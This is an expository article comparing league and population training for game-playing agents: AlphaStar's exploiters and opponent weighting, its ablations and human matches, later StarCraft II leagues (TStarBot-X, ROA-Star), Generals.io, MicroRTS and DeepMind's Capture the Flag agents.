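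Czarnecki and colleagues' StarCraft data are harder to interpret because they come from 900 agents in AlphaStar's league. The early agents look as if they were designed to lose, because later agents trained to beat them, while the early agents never trained to defend themselves. The researchers warn that the result shows the geometry of AlphaStar's training and not necessarily that of StarCraft.

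"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues that cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most common at middling skill levels and rare at the top. If that is roughly right, a program that starts by imitating people, as AlphaStar did, skips much of the range where cycles are most common and needs a less varied pool of opponents from then on. The Go program KataGo is a reason not to rely on this too much. It should be near the top, but it is still part of a cycle: it beats human amateurs, who beat an adversary program that beats KataGo.

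### Who trained against whom

Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's league as having twelve learning agents, four for each race: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main agents trained to beat everyone in the league, and DeepMind later tested them against people. Main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 players, most of them frozen copies of the learning agents.

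| Agent | Opponents | When the system saves a frozen copy | Reset to the imitation policy after saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all past players; 15% PFSP against past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or past copies of them while it is still weak | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
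| League exploiter | PFSP against all past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance |

A main agent plays 15 per cent of its training games against opponents it has forgotten how to beat and exploiters that give it trouble. If there are none, those games go to self-play among the latest main agents of all three races.

DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by trying to expose the player's flaws. They don't need to be able to beat anyone else. In an interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch showed a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, credited this to reinforcement learning, and especially to the exploiters,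 which would probably have slipped through any gap.

### Two ways to prioritise opponents

PFSP's default weighting is (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the agent's win rate against an opponent. AlphaStar also uses the weighting *x*(1 − *x*). Suppose an agent beats three opponents in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games. With *p* = 2, the default weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by this total gives the probabilities in the third column.

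| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Fictitious self-play | PFSP, weight (1 − *x*)² | PFSP, weight *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Under the default weighting, an exploiter that has just been reset would lose nearly every game and so learn very little. The second weighting is highest for evenly matched opponents and falls to zero for those the agent always beats or never beats. Main exploiters use it to choose which past versions of the main agents to practise against, and struggling main agents use it too.

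The default weighting favours opponents that beat the agent, which Balduzzi and colleagues argue makes agents less varied. Rock, for example, would learn to beat paper and so become more like scissors. Their own algorithm instead trains each agent against opponents it already beats or draws with. In two games about dividing up limited resources, it produced stronger populations than self-play, fictitious play or training against the equilibrium mixture. This does not necessarily conflict with AlphaStar's weighting, because its main agents needed to be hard to beat and the exploiters could provide much of the variety.

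### Human games at every stage

An agent that explores at random has almost no chance of discovering most of what people do in StarCraft, because it has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and is rewarded only for the result at the end of the game. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building air units, it will handle them badly and lose more often, so it will learn to avoid them long before it learns to use them well.

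AlphaStar began by imitating people. Its network learned to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, then trained further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Along with the state of the game, the network received a summary of the human player's strategy, which listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made and everything that appeared later in the game. This let the network learn many separate human strategies instead of an average of them.

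Human games continued to influence the agents throughout reinforcement learning. A KL penalty discouraged the agents from moving far from the imitation policy. In some games, the main agents also received a summary of a randomly chosen human game and extra reward for following it. The system measured how closely an agent followed the human opening by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn its build order into the human one. In other games, the agent chose its own strategy, as it did in the later tests against people.

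The exploiters also started from human play. Each main exploiter returned to the imitation policy after every attempt, and league exploiters often did. Human games therefore supplied the league's initial variety, and training against other agents selected from it and developed it further. This probably also affected which weaknesses the exploiters found, because a variation on human play is easier to reach from the imitation policy than an attack like the rings that beat KataGo, which came from an attacker that started with random play.

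The exploiters also had little time to train. Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps per second, so a main exploiter had at most about 22 hours before its next reset, around 2 per cent of a main agent's training time. By comparison, the original cyclic adversary used about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. A weakness that takes more than about 22 hours of training to exploit could have survived in AlphaStar's main agents. Later StarCraft projects tried to train better exploiters in smaller leagues.

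### Removing the human data

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaStar separately in a simpler setting, with one map and only Protoss against Protoss. Each run lasted 10 billion steps, or a little over two days at the speed of the full league. Except in experiments about the opponents, the runs used only main agents, which spent half their games on self-play and half on PFSP. The Elo ratings below have their own scale, on which a program that never acts is rated zero.

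| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation alone, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summaries and their rewards | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was worse than the weakest built-in opponent DeepMind tested, which scored 418. Starting from imitation made an enormous difference. Reinforcement learning then added only 84 points on its own, but more when a KL penalty kept the agent close to human play. DeepMind attributes this to reinforcement learning concentrating on whichever strategies are easiest to improve. The agent practises the others less, so they start to look worse than they are, and eventually it abandons them. The penalty makes it harder for the agent to abandon a strategy that people use.

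The experiment leaves open whether StarCraft can be learned without human games. The run was short, and the agent had no shaped rewards like those that helped OpenAI Five learn from scratch. The test opponents may also have favoured agents trained on human data. They included 17 strategies that DeepMind had trained from human build orders and 40 players from the full league, all of which descended from the imitation policy. An agent with an effective but unfamiliar style would still have faced opponents based on human play.

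### Changing the opponents

In the experiments on opponents, every agent used human data in the same way. The ratings are for the main agents.

| Opponents in training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 |
| PFSP | 1,273 |
| Self-play | 1,519 |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters in the league | 1,693 |
| The same, with both main and league exploiters | 1,824 |

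Fictitious self-play came last despite its convergence guarantee. The guarantee covers only the average policy after unlimited training, but this test rated individual agents after a short run.

Agents trained by self-play alone were rated within 21 points of those trained by a mixture of self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), but they forgot much more about how to beat their earlier versions. Forgetting was measured by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This was 46 per cent for self-play and between 69 and 71 per cent for the other three methods without exploiters. An agent trained by self-play alone would therefore typically lose more often than not to some earlier version of itself, even though its rating against the test opponents was high.

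The exploiters added 284 points in total. Some of the test opponents were league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had trained with exploiters may have been better prepared for them. This is still some of the best evidence that exploiters make main agents stronger, because the main agents' use of human data stayed the same.

Vinyals and colleagues also measured how well the whole population performed, using a score defined by Balduzzi and colleagues. Two populations play each other, each choosing the best mixture of its members, and the score is the expected result. In rock-paper-scissors, counting a draw as half a win, a population with only rock scores 0 against one with all three moves. A population with rock and paper scores one third, and one with all three scores one half. AlphaStar's score rose from 6 per cent with main agents alone to 35 per cent with main exploiters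 added and 62 per cent with both kinds of exploiter. Part of this rise is expected, because the exploiters belong to the population and add strategies to its mixture. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than the Elo ratings that the main agents became harder to exploit.

Removing human data lowered the agents' strength by 1,391 points, far more than the 284 points gained by adding exploiters, although removing one thing and adding another aren't directly comparable. None of these experiments measured whether the agents played like people. DeepMind could have compared each agent's move probabilities with those of the imitation policy, as training already did to compute the KL penalty, but Vinyals and colleagues don't report this comparison. We therefore don't know whether the exploiters made the main agents play more like humans by punishing eccentric habits, or less like humans by forcing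 them to find new defences.

### Three million circles

Vinyals and colleagues counted circles in the full league, meaning trios in which each player beats the next in at least 70 per cent of games. They found about 3 million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The league's 900 players can form about 121 million trios, so roughly 2.5 per cent of all trios were circles. The smaller number of main agents can't explain such a large difference. Even if the league had saved only 100 main agents, they would have formed 161,700 trios, and 200 circles would be about 0.1 per cent of them.

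Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so they don't seem to have been cycling through the same strategies. Vinyals and colleagues found similar evidence when they recalculated the league's equilibrium during training, since this mixture of players gave most of its weight to recent ones. One player, for example, entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely overtaken it.

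The main exploiters also did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents became harder to attack. But every main exploiter started again from the same policy and trained for less than a day, while its target kept improving. Their decline shows that weaknesses became harder to find in that time, but not whether a longer attack would have found them. The main agents also got better against the 17 human-based strategies mentioned above, which they had never met in training.

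### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018, before this league existed. This early version beat TLO 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, by the same score. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race this version could play. AlphaStar played on a single map and could see everything visible to its units at once, without moving a camera.

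DeepMind's January 2019 blog post about these matches, *AlphaStar*, describes an earlier form of the league. This version ran for 14 days, and each agent had its own goal, such as beating one particular rival or winning with more of a certain unit. Early in the league, agents often used risky surprise attacks. Later strategies included building more workers than a base would normally have. PCGamesN noticed the extra workers in the games against TLO, along with other differences from how professionals usually play, such as repeatedly attacking up ramps and not walling off the base early in the game.

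DeepMind drew the agents for these matches from the equilibrium mixture of the league, and no agent played twice. This gave some of the protection that an average strategy has in fictitious play, because the professionals couldn't know which strategy they would face. They also couldn't find a weakness in one game and exploit it against the same agent in the next.

Speed may have decided some of these games. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. But Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game and were mostly switches between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's were precise commands in battle. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more actions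 per minute for at least five seconds of combat. In the 15 professional games Korzekwa checked, no player clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat, excluding unnecessary actions.

In January 2019, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera to see different parts of the map. The agent had built mostly Stalkers, and MaNa defeated them with an army of Immortals after repeatedly drawing its units out of position. Korzekwa suggests that the agent may have lost because it struggled with the camera, because it had trained for only seven days, or because of a weakness that earlier versions may have shared but nobody had discovered. He thinks the first two reasons mattered most. Agents with about that much training had lost 94 per cent of their games to the ones that beat MaNa in December. But DeepMind's internal rating for the camera version was over 7,000, nearly as high as for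 the version without a camera, so the rating did not reveal the weakness.

### Ninety games on Battle.net

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The new version viewed the game through an in-game camera and could take no more than 22 actions in any five seconds. European players could opt in to the experiment, but AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and DeepMind did not tell players when they were facing it.

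After 44 days in the league, AlphaStar had ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players in the region. It won 61 of its 90 final games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. The version trained only to imitate people averaged 3,699, above 84 per cent of players. Human games alone were therefore enough to reach a good amateur level, and the remaining improvement came from reinforcement learning in the league.

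Vinyals and colleagues say that the test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. Opponents met it through normal matchmaking and did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so they had little chance to study its habits and return with a plan. The public test of OpenAI Five was much harsher in this respect.

### Did it feel human?

TLO, who co-wrote the paper and helped to design AlphaStar's restrictions, said that the restricted version "doesn't feel superhuman". Its control of units was excellent, but no better than a person could in theory achieve. It also missed some things when he attacked in several places at once, which he found "more human-like" than the unrestricted version. His comments were more about how the agent controlled the game than which strategies it chose.

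Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional who advised the team, thought AlphaStar's speed was like that of the best professionals but called its gameplay "unimaginably unusual". He credited the league for the unusual play. He may be right, but nobody compared the style of agents trained with and without it. MaNa also said that AlphaStar had developed its own strategies, though in December he had been surprised by its "very human style of gameplay". These opinions are compatible if AlphaStar handled its units roughly as people do but combined them into unfamiliar strategies.

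The limit on actions may also have shaped AlphaStar's style. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that its play had been "a little bit degenerate" before DeepMind tightened the limit. It often relied on one type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack, but its strategies became more varied very soon after the change. The simplified experiments fit this account, since raising or removing the limit lowered the agent's Elo rating. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent with more actions may spend its training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

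AlphaStar also made mistakes that skilled people rarely make. TLO had seen it destroy its own units with an ability that damages everything in an area. Korzekwa reviewed recordings from players who believed they had met AlphaStar on Battle.net. Their opponent sometimes trapped itself in its own base with buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck to a plan that clearly wasn't working. It also never used the keyboard shortcuts for groups of units that all strong players rely on. AlphaStar doesn't need these shortcuts, because its interface lets it select any set of units directly.

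The recordings date from before DeepMind published its results, so some of them may show an earlier version than the one that received the final ratings. They are also a biased sample, because players were more likely to suspect they had faced AlphaStar, and to share the game, when something odd had happened. However, MaNa said he could still spot some of the finished system's weaknesses. Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

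## StarCraft II after AlphaStar: smaller leagues and better exploiters

The final AlphaStar's ninety games on Battle.net are public, so anyone can study its losses. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report that players in Grandmaster, the top rank, beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. In a cannon rush, a Protoss player secretly builds Photon Cannons, normally defensive towers, next to the opponent's base. Huang and colleagues attribute these losses to poor scouting, because AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was building. They built ROA-Star to correct this. An earlier program, TStarBot-X, had tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power.

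### How people beat AlphaStar

*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) describes each of the ninety games, so we can check this account. AlphaStar lost 29 of them. Going by Liu's descriptions, opponents built cannons near its bases in nine games and won seven. Another seven losses came from other early attacks, often launched from buildings hidden near AlphaStar's base. Early attacks therefore account for about half of the defeats, which supports Huang and colleagues. But AlphaStar also defeated at least five early attacks that didn't involve cannons.

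Liu thinks that AlphaStar had learned to stop the usual form of the cannon rush. In one loss, the opponent changed the rush slightly by building in a narrow space, which separated AlphaStar's workers and kept them from destroying the cannon in time. KataGo's repaired versions had a similar problem with new kinds of ring.

Many of the other losses were ordinary defeats by strong players in long games, but some included blunders that people would easily avoid. In one game, AlphaStar lost the only unit that could reveal the enemy's invisible Lurkers and never replaced it. In another, it spent about five minutes trying to build where the rules don't allow its buildings.

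AlphaStar's plans also varied little. Its Protoss agent harassed enemy workers with Adepts and then Oracles in all 27 games where Liu could identify a strategy. Its Zerg agent built a second base and then Ravagers in 28 of 30 games. By comparison, Liu mentions a professional who used a different tactic in each of the six games of one final.

*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a LessWrong post by a follower of the game, similarly describes a few well-executed plans and weak reactions to the opponent. It also argues that the league's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks, so the Terran and Protoss agents never practised against late-game Zerg armies and did worse against human Zerg players. The final games don't show worse results against Zerg. In Liu's tables, the Terran and Protoss agents lost 7 of 27 games against Zerg and 10 of 33 against the other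 races, though the opponents' skill varied.

According to comments on the post, AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four of five games at a later exhibition. It lost the game it played as Terran, in which it kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack while Serral's late-game army destroyed them. At the same event, a streamer beat AlphaStar 7–3. The streamer's better score suggests that finding an agent's weaknesses takes a different skill from winning ordinary tournaments.

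### A copied league that settled on five units

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a program trained only to play Zerg against Zerg on a single map. Like AlphaStar, the program first learned to imitate people, in its case from 309,571 recorded games. It then trained in a league that processed about a fiftieth as many steps per second as AlphaStar's, although AlphaStar had to learn three races and four maps.

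Han and colleagues began by copying AlphaStar's league, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Within five days, nearly all the agents had gradually narrowed their armies to the same five units: Zerglings, Banelings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens. An earlier attempt with a different network ran for more than 20 days and ended with much the same armies.

They attribute this partly to the exploiters' short training. AlphaStar's main exploiters could train for up to 4 billion steps before a reset. On the smaller system, that would have taken over ten days, and very few new opponents would have joined the league in that time. With shorter training, the exploiters were too weak to challenge the main agent and fell further behind as it improved. The main agent also responded less and less to the summaries of human strategies that were supposed to keep its play varied.

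The small scale may not be the whole explanation, because AlphaStar's play was also narrow in Zerg-against-Zerg games. Han and colleagues counted the units in its public games of this match-up and found only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. They suggest that other strategies are hard to discover in this match-up, or that good play doesn't need them. AlphaStar won six of its seven final games in the match-up, which is consistent with good play needing little variety. It lost the other to an early attack by Zerglings and workers.

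### Starting exploiters from different human styles

To restore variety, Han and colleagues made six copies of the imitation policy and trained each one further on human games that featured a particular unit or plan, such as flying Mutalisks or an immediate attack with workers. They then added three kinds of exploiter, which all train against the main agent but restart from different places.

| Exploiter | Where it restarts |
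|---|---|
| Specific | One of the six specialised imitation policies |
| Evolutionary | The past evolutionary exploiter that does best against the main agent |
| Adaptive evolutionary | The latest version in a line of descent that beats the main agent in 20–50% of games, choosing the one closest to 50%; if there is none, the imitation policy |

The specific exploiters keep different human styles in the league, and a KL penalty holds each one close to its own style. The other two kinds don't have to restart from scratch each time, so successive exploiters can keep improving over several short training periods. Han and colleagues also kept ordinary main exploiters but dropped the league exploiters.

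They also wrote rules for a few critical situations. For example, an agent that sees flying enemies should prepare units that can shoot them down, and one that sees signs of Lurkers should make an Overseer, which reveals invisible units. In these situations, another KL penalty pulls the agent towards the action in the rule.

With these changes, the league kept producing a much wider range of units. The finished main agent answered Mutalisks with Hydralisks, and Lurkers with Overseers, as a human player would. Han and colleagues present these responses as a sign of robustness, but the agent had learned both from the rules, so they are little evidence of what the exploiters contributed. The comparison between the two leagues is also limited, because Han and colleagues changed the exploiters' roles, starting points and resets all at once, and counted units without testing which main agent was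 stronger.

Three ranked players then tested the main agent. A player from Diamond, two ranks below Grandmaster, lost every game (4–0 in the paper's results, 5–0 in its introduction). Two players from the rank in between, Master, lost 5–0 and 4–1. But everyone had to play Zerg, and both Master players specialised in other races. The agent also didn't have to use a camera. The agent's only loss was to Lurkers, because it handled its Overseers badly.

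### Giving exploiters a goal

ROA-Star plays only Protoss against Protoss, also on one map. Its league has a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. Huang and colleagues ran AlphaStar's league design on their own hardware and found that the exploiters gradually became unable to beat the main agent. They suspect that searching for weaknesses without guidance becomes too difficult once the main agent is strong.

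They therefore gave most exploiters a goal, which was to carry out one of 193 strategy summaries taken from human games. After a reset, an exploiter keeps the same goal until the next one. The goals come in two kinds:

- **Exploitative** exploiters start as a copy of the current main agent. Their goal comes from the tenth of the summaries with which the main agent wins most often. By practising only this strategy, they can learn to execute it better than the main agent does.
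- **Explorative** exploiters start from the imitation policy. Their goal comes from the 15 per cent of summaries that the main agent follows least accurately, so they practise strategies it has neglected.

At each reset, an exploiter has a 30 per cent chance of becoming exploitative, a 50 per cent chance of becoming explorative and a 20 per cent chance of having no goal.

The explorative exploiters needed a new reward for following human build orders. Under AlphaStar's reward, an agent that skips only the fifth of twenty items still scores well, even if the plan depends on that item. The new reward counts correct items only up to the first mistake, so this agent would get credit for four. An extra term in the training loss pushes the agent towards the item it missed.

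Huang and colleagues tested both rewards on six rarely used strategies. With AlphaStar's reward, the exploiters had not learned to build the last item after 400 million steps. With the new reward and the extra term, they built it 50 to 80 per cent of the time when they had built everything before it correctly.

### Teaching agents to scout

Huang and colleagues also trained a separate network on human games to guess what the opponent is hiding. It uses the enemy units and buildings seen so far to estimate how many units of each type the opponent has, what the opponent is researching, and whether the opponent has hidden buildings near the agent's base. The agent receives a summary of these guesses along with its normal view of the game.

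A further reward encourages scouting. The system scores each of the network's guesses about the opponent by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct answer, and adds up the scores. Suppose the opponent has secretly built a Dark Shrine, which allows invisible units. If the network gives this a probability of 10 per cent, the score is 2.30. If a scout then sees something that raises the probability to 80 per cent, the score falls to 0.22 and the agent earns the difference, 2.08. The system calculates this reward every 30 seconds and doesn't punish the agent if the guesses get worse.

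To test these changes, Huang and colleagues trained several leagues for five days each with the same computing power, then played the leagues' main agents against each other. The table shows each agent's lowest win rate against any other.

| League | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar's league | 6% |
| The same, with random goals for exploiters | 12% |
| The same, with opponent modelling | 19% |
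| The same, with exploitative and explorative goals | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with those goals and opponent modelling | 50% |

This comparison is more informative than the one in TStarBot-X because it isolates the effect of the goals. Random goals helped, and choosing goals according to the main agent's record helped more. But the test measured only strength against a few related agents, none of which had trained specifically to attack the finished main agents.

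Opponent modelling helped most against an agent that relied on Stalkers, raising the win rate from 22 to 52 per cent. Against three other specialised opponents, the win rate rose by 6 to 10 percentage points.

### Sixty games against professionals

After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, who ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players. It drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8. Each professional played ten games, then ten more a week later, and could study recordings during the breaks. Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for its weaknesses. Jieshi and MacSed chose to be paid 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss, while Cyan took a flat 100 per game. ROA-Star had to leave about 130 milliseconds between actions and averaged fewer than 240 actions per minute.

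It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, the second-ranked Protoss player, winning the first 2–0 and losing the second 2–1.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the three professionals did not find a strategy that could beat ROA-Star consistently. The scores cast some doubt on this. ROA-Star led every player early on, but Jieshi and MacSed finished level with it, so they must have won most of their later games. They may have been learning to exploit it when the test ended. Even so, this was a much better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games on Battle.net.

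Huang and colleagues say that ROA-Star used orders of magnitude less computing power than AlphaStar, which seems overstated. ROA-Star's main agent trained for 44 billion steps, compared with about 190 billion for each of AlphaStar's main agents. The whole league, with four learning agents instead of twelve, used about 13 times fewer steps, but AlphaStar's league covered three races, so ROA-Star used roughly four times fewer steps per race.

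### Human strategies, new ones and bad habits

Neither team reports an exploiter finding a strategy unknown to people. Much of the variety in both leagues came from human games, through the six specialised policies in TStarBot-X and the 193 summaries in ROA-Star. Huang and colleagues found that their exploiters used strategies missing from the copied league, such as building close to the opponent's base, a trick human players already know.

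They also measured how varied the exploiters were. They recorded what each one built in 100 games against the same opponent, calculated how similar every pair was, and took the determinant of the table of similarities. For two agents with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is zero if they are identical and close to one if they have little in common. ROA-Star's exploiters scored 0.229 and those in the copied league scored 0.002. The score doesn't measure how much the exploiters differ from people.

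An exploiter can also give the main agent a bad habit. For a while, TStarBot-X's main agent built defences against flying units whenever its opponent walled off a base, even without seeing any sign of an air attack. A strong exploiter in the league at the time would build a wall and then attack with Mutalisks. The defence made sense against this exploiter but would look superstitious to a human opponent who built a wall for some other reason.

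Han and colleagues measured how closely their main agent's opening matched the human build order it was supposed to follow. The opening moved further from that build order during reinforcement learning, even though the agent was sometimes rewarded for staying close. In a two-day experiment without exploiters, they gave this reward in every game. The opening then stopped drifting, but the agent improved much more slowly. This suggests that some of the agent's strength came from departing from human openings, or at least that following them closely slowed learning.

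They didn't make the same measurement in the copied league, and Huang and colleagues report only strength, variety and scouting. So we can't tell whether more varied exploiters made the main agent more or less conventional.

Professionals didn't necessarily adopt AlphaStar's unusual habits, such as building extra workers, apparently as insurance against attacks on them. According to a comment on the LessWrong post, no professional seemed to have built extra workers for the same reason in 1,003 later games in GSL, a leading Korean tournament.

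### A strategy game without a league

An agent can become strong at a real-time strategy game without a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a game simpler than StarCraft II, in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base. The agent trained only against its current self, used no human games, and its only reward depended on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings and beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

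The agent that played these matches used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. In tests, the averaged network was 65 Elo points stronger on average than the latest network. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains skills against opponents that the latest network no longer faces, which is also the purpose of training against past versions.

The new Generals.io agent won 22 of 23 games against an earlier one that had used imitation, shaped rewards and a population of three models, and lost the other because of a connection failure. The two agents also differed in their networks and training, so the score doesn't show that the population was useless. Generals.io may also need a league less than StarCraft does, because its units are all alike and its armies don't beat each other in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Straka and colleagues measured how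 strong the agent was, not how closely its play resembled a human's.

In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) kept the league the same and changed the agent. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research, they trained an ordinary agent and one that follows commands such as "build heavy units". A separate program chooses the commands based on what it has seen of the opponent. Against the two strongest opponents that neither agent had met in training, the command-following agent won 97 and 34 per cent of games, compared with 55 and 1 per cent for the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent's weakness against unfamiliar opponents therefore did not come only from its choice of training opponents.

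But explicit goals don't guarantee different behaviour. Leenders and colleagues found that the army's position was almost the same in games with and without the "offence" command, even though the agent carried out the command 79 per cent of the time by the game's own criterion.

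## Capture the Flag, hide-and-seek and chess: training many different agents at once

In AlphaStar's league and its successors, exploiters trained to attack the main agents. A population can also consist of equals that all train to win, playing both with and against each other. DeepMind trained agents this way for Capture the Flag, a team game within the shooter Quake III Arena. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned by self-play without such a population, and a group of AlphaZero chess players earned rewards for playing differently from one another. Comparing these projects helps to separate the effect of training with a variety of agents from the effects of rewards, architecture and the game itself.

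### Thirty agents with their own rewards

In Capture the Flag, each team has a base with a flag in it. A player scores by carrying the other team's flag home while their own flag is safe at its base. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and are sent back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in teams of two on a large set of computer-generated maps. The agents did not learn by copying human games. Each agent saw only the pixels of its own view, and 15 times a second it chose among 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging.

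Thirty agents trained at once. For each game, the system picked one agent at random and then drew three others, favouring those of similar strength. Each candidate's weight in the draw was exp(−18(*x* − 0.5)²), where *x* is the first agent's chance of beating it. An equally strong agent had a weight of 1, one that the first agent beat 70 per cent of the time had 0.49, and one that it beat 90 per cent of the time had 0.06. The system then split the four agents into teams at random, which varied teammates as well as opponents. The pool held no past versions, so any variety had to come from differences among the current agents.

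Because a game's result comes only after 4,500 actions, each agent also had its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the enemy flag, tagging an opponent or losing a flag. The designers decided whether each event started out as good or bad, but the size of each reward started at a random value between 0.1 and 10. Reinforcement learning then trained each agent to collect its own rewards, while population-based training selected the rewards that led to wins.

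At intervals, the system compared an agent with another member of the population, using their Elo ratings to estimate the chance that two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If the stronger agent's chance passed a threshold, given in the paper as 70 per cent, the system replaced the weaker agent's network, rewards and settings with copies of the stronger one's. A team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings, so a lead of about 74 points per agent is enough for a 70 per cent chance. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by a fifth, and the agent trained for at least 1,000 games before the next such change.

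The rewards changed as the agents improved. At first, the reward for picking up the enemy flag was high. It later fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. The agents also began to defend their own base more often.

### What the population added to self-play

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained simpler agents, adding parts of the method step by step. An agent trained by self-play with a reward only for the result learned nothing. With the standard Quake points as rewards, such as 6 for a capture and 1 for picking up the flag, self-play worked better but stopped improving before it reached the level of the strongest human players. The full version, called FTW ("For The Win"), passed that level after about 180,000 of its 450,000 training games, according to a graph in the blog post *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019).

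The clearest figures come from a side test in which two copies of an agent fetched flags on unfamiliar maps without any opponents.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, standard points | 9 |
| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two speeds (FTW) | 37 |

Quake's scripted bots scored 14. The two-speed network has a fast part that updates at every step and a slow part that updates every 5 to 20 steps, which helps the agent remember where it has been.

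Moving from self-play to a population added five flags, fewer than the evolved rewards or the new network added. Some of those five may have come from better learning settings rather than from training with a wider variety of agents, because the population evolved its settings while the self-play agent's stayed fixed. But the test had no opponents, so it could easily have missed the main benefit of training against many of them.

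### Agents as opponents and teammates

Forty people with experience of first-person games then joined a tournament. The organisers put people and agents into random teams on new maps without telling the players who was who. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags than a team of two agents. Teams of two people never beat two agents, while mixed teams won about 5 per cent of their games against them.

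In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than other participants, but the blog post gives no scores. The players couldn't talk to each other, which probably made the human teammates seem less cooperative than usual. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games* reports that Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, doubted whether the agents were cooperating at all. He thought each one simply understood the game's strategies very well.

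Accuracy and quick reactions explained only part of the agents' advantage. They hit with 80 per cent of their tags, compared with 48 per cent for people, and tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after first seeing one, compared with 559 milliseconds for people. But when Jaderberg and colleagues later trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, strong human players still won only 21 per cent of games against them.

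Two professional game testers also spent twelve hours looking for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On a single map, they could win consistently after six hours. They drew plans of the agents' preferred routes, then talked to each other as they carried flags around those routes. When the map changed every game, they won 25 per cent of games and drew 6 per cent. The testers could therefore exploit the agents' habits on a map they had learned, but they found no strategy that worked on every map.

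### Most human-like before the end of training

Unlike the studies of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, this one measured how much the agents' behaviour differed from people's. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 56 facts about each moment of play, such as which room a player was in and who was carrying a flag. They used machine learning to sort two-second stretches of these records into 32 behaviours, and counted how often each type of player showed each one. They compared the counts using the Hellinger distance, which is zero when two players divide their time in the same way and one when they have no behaviour in common.

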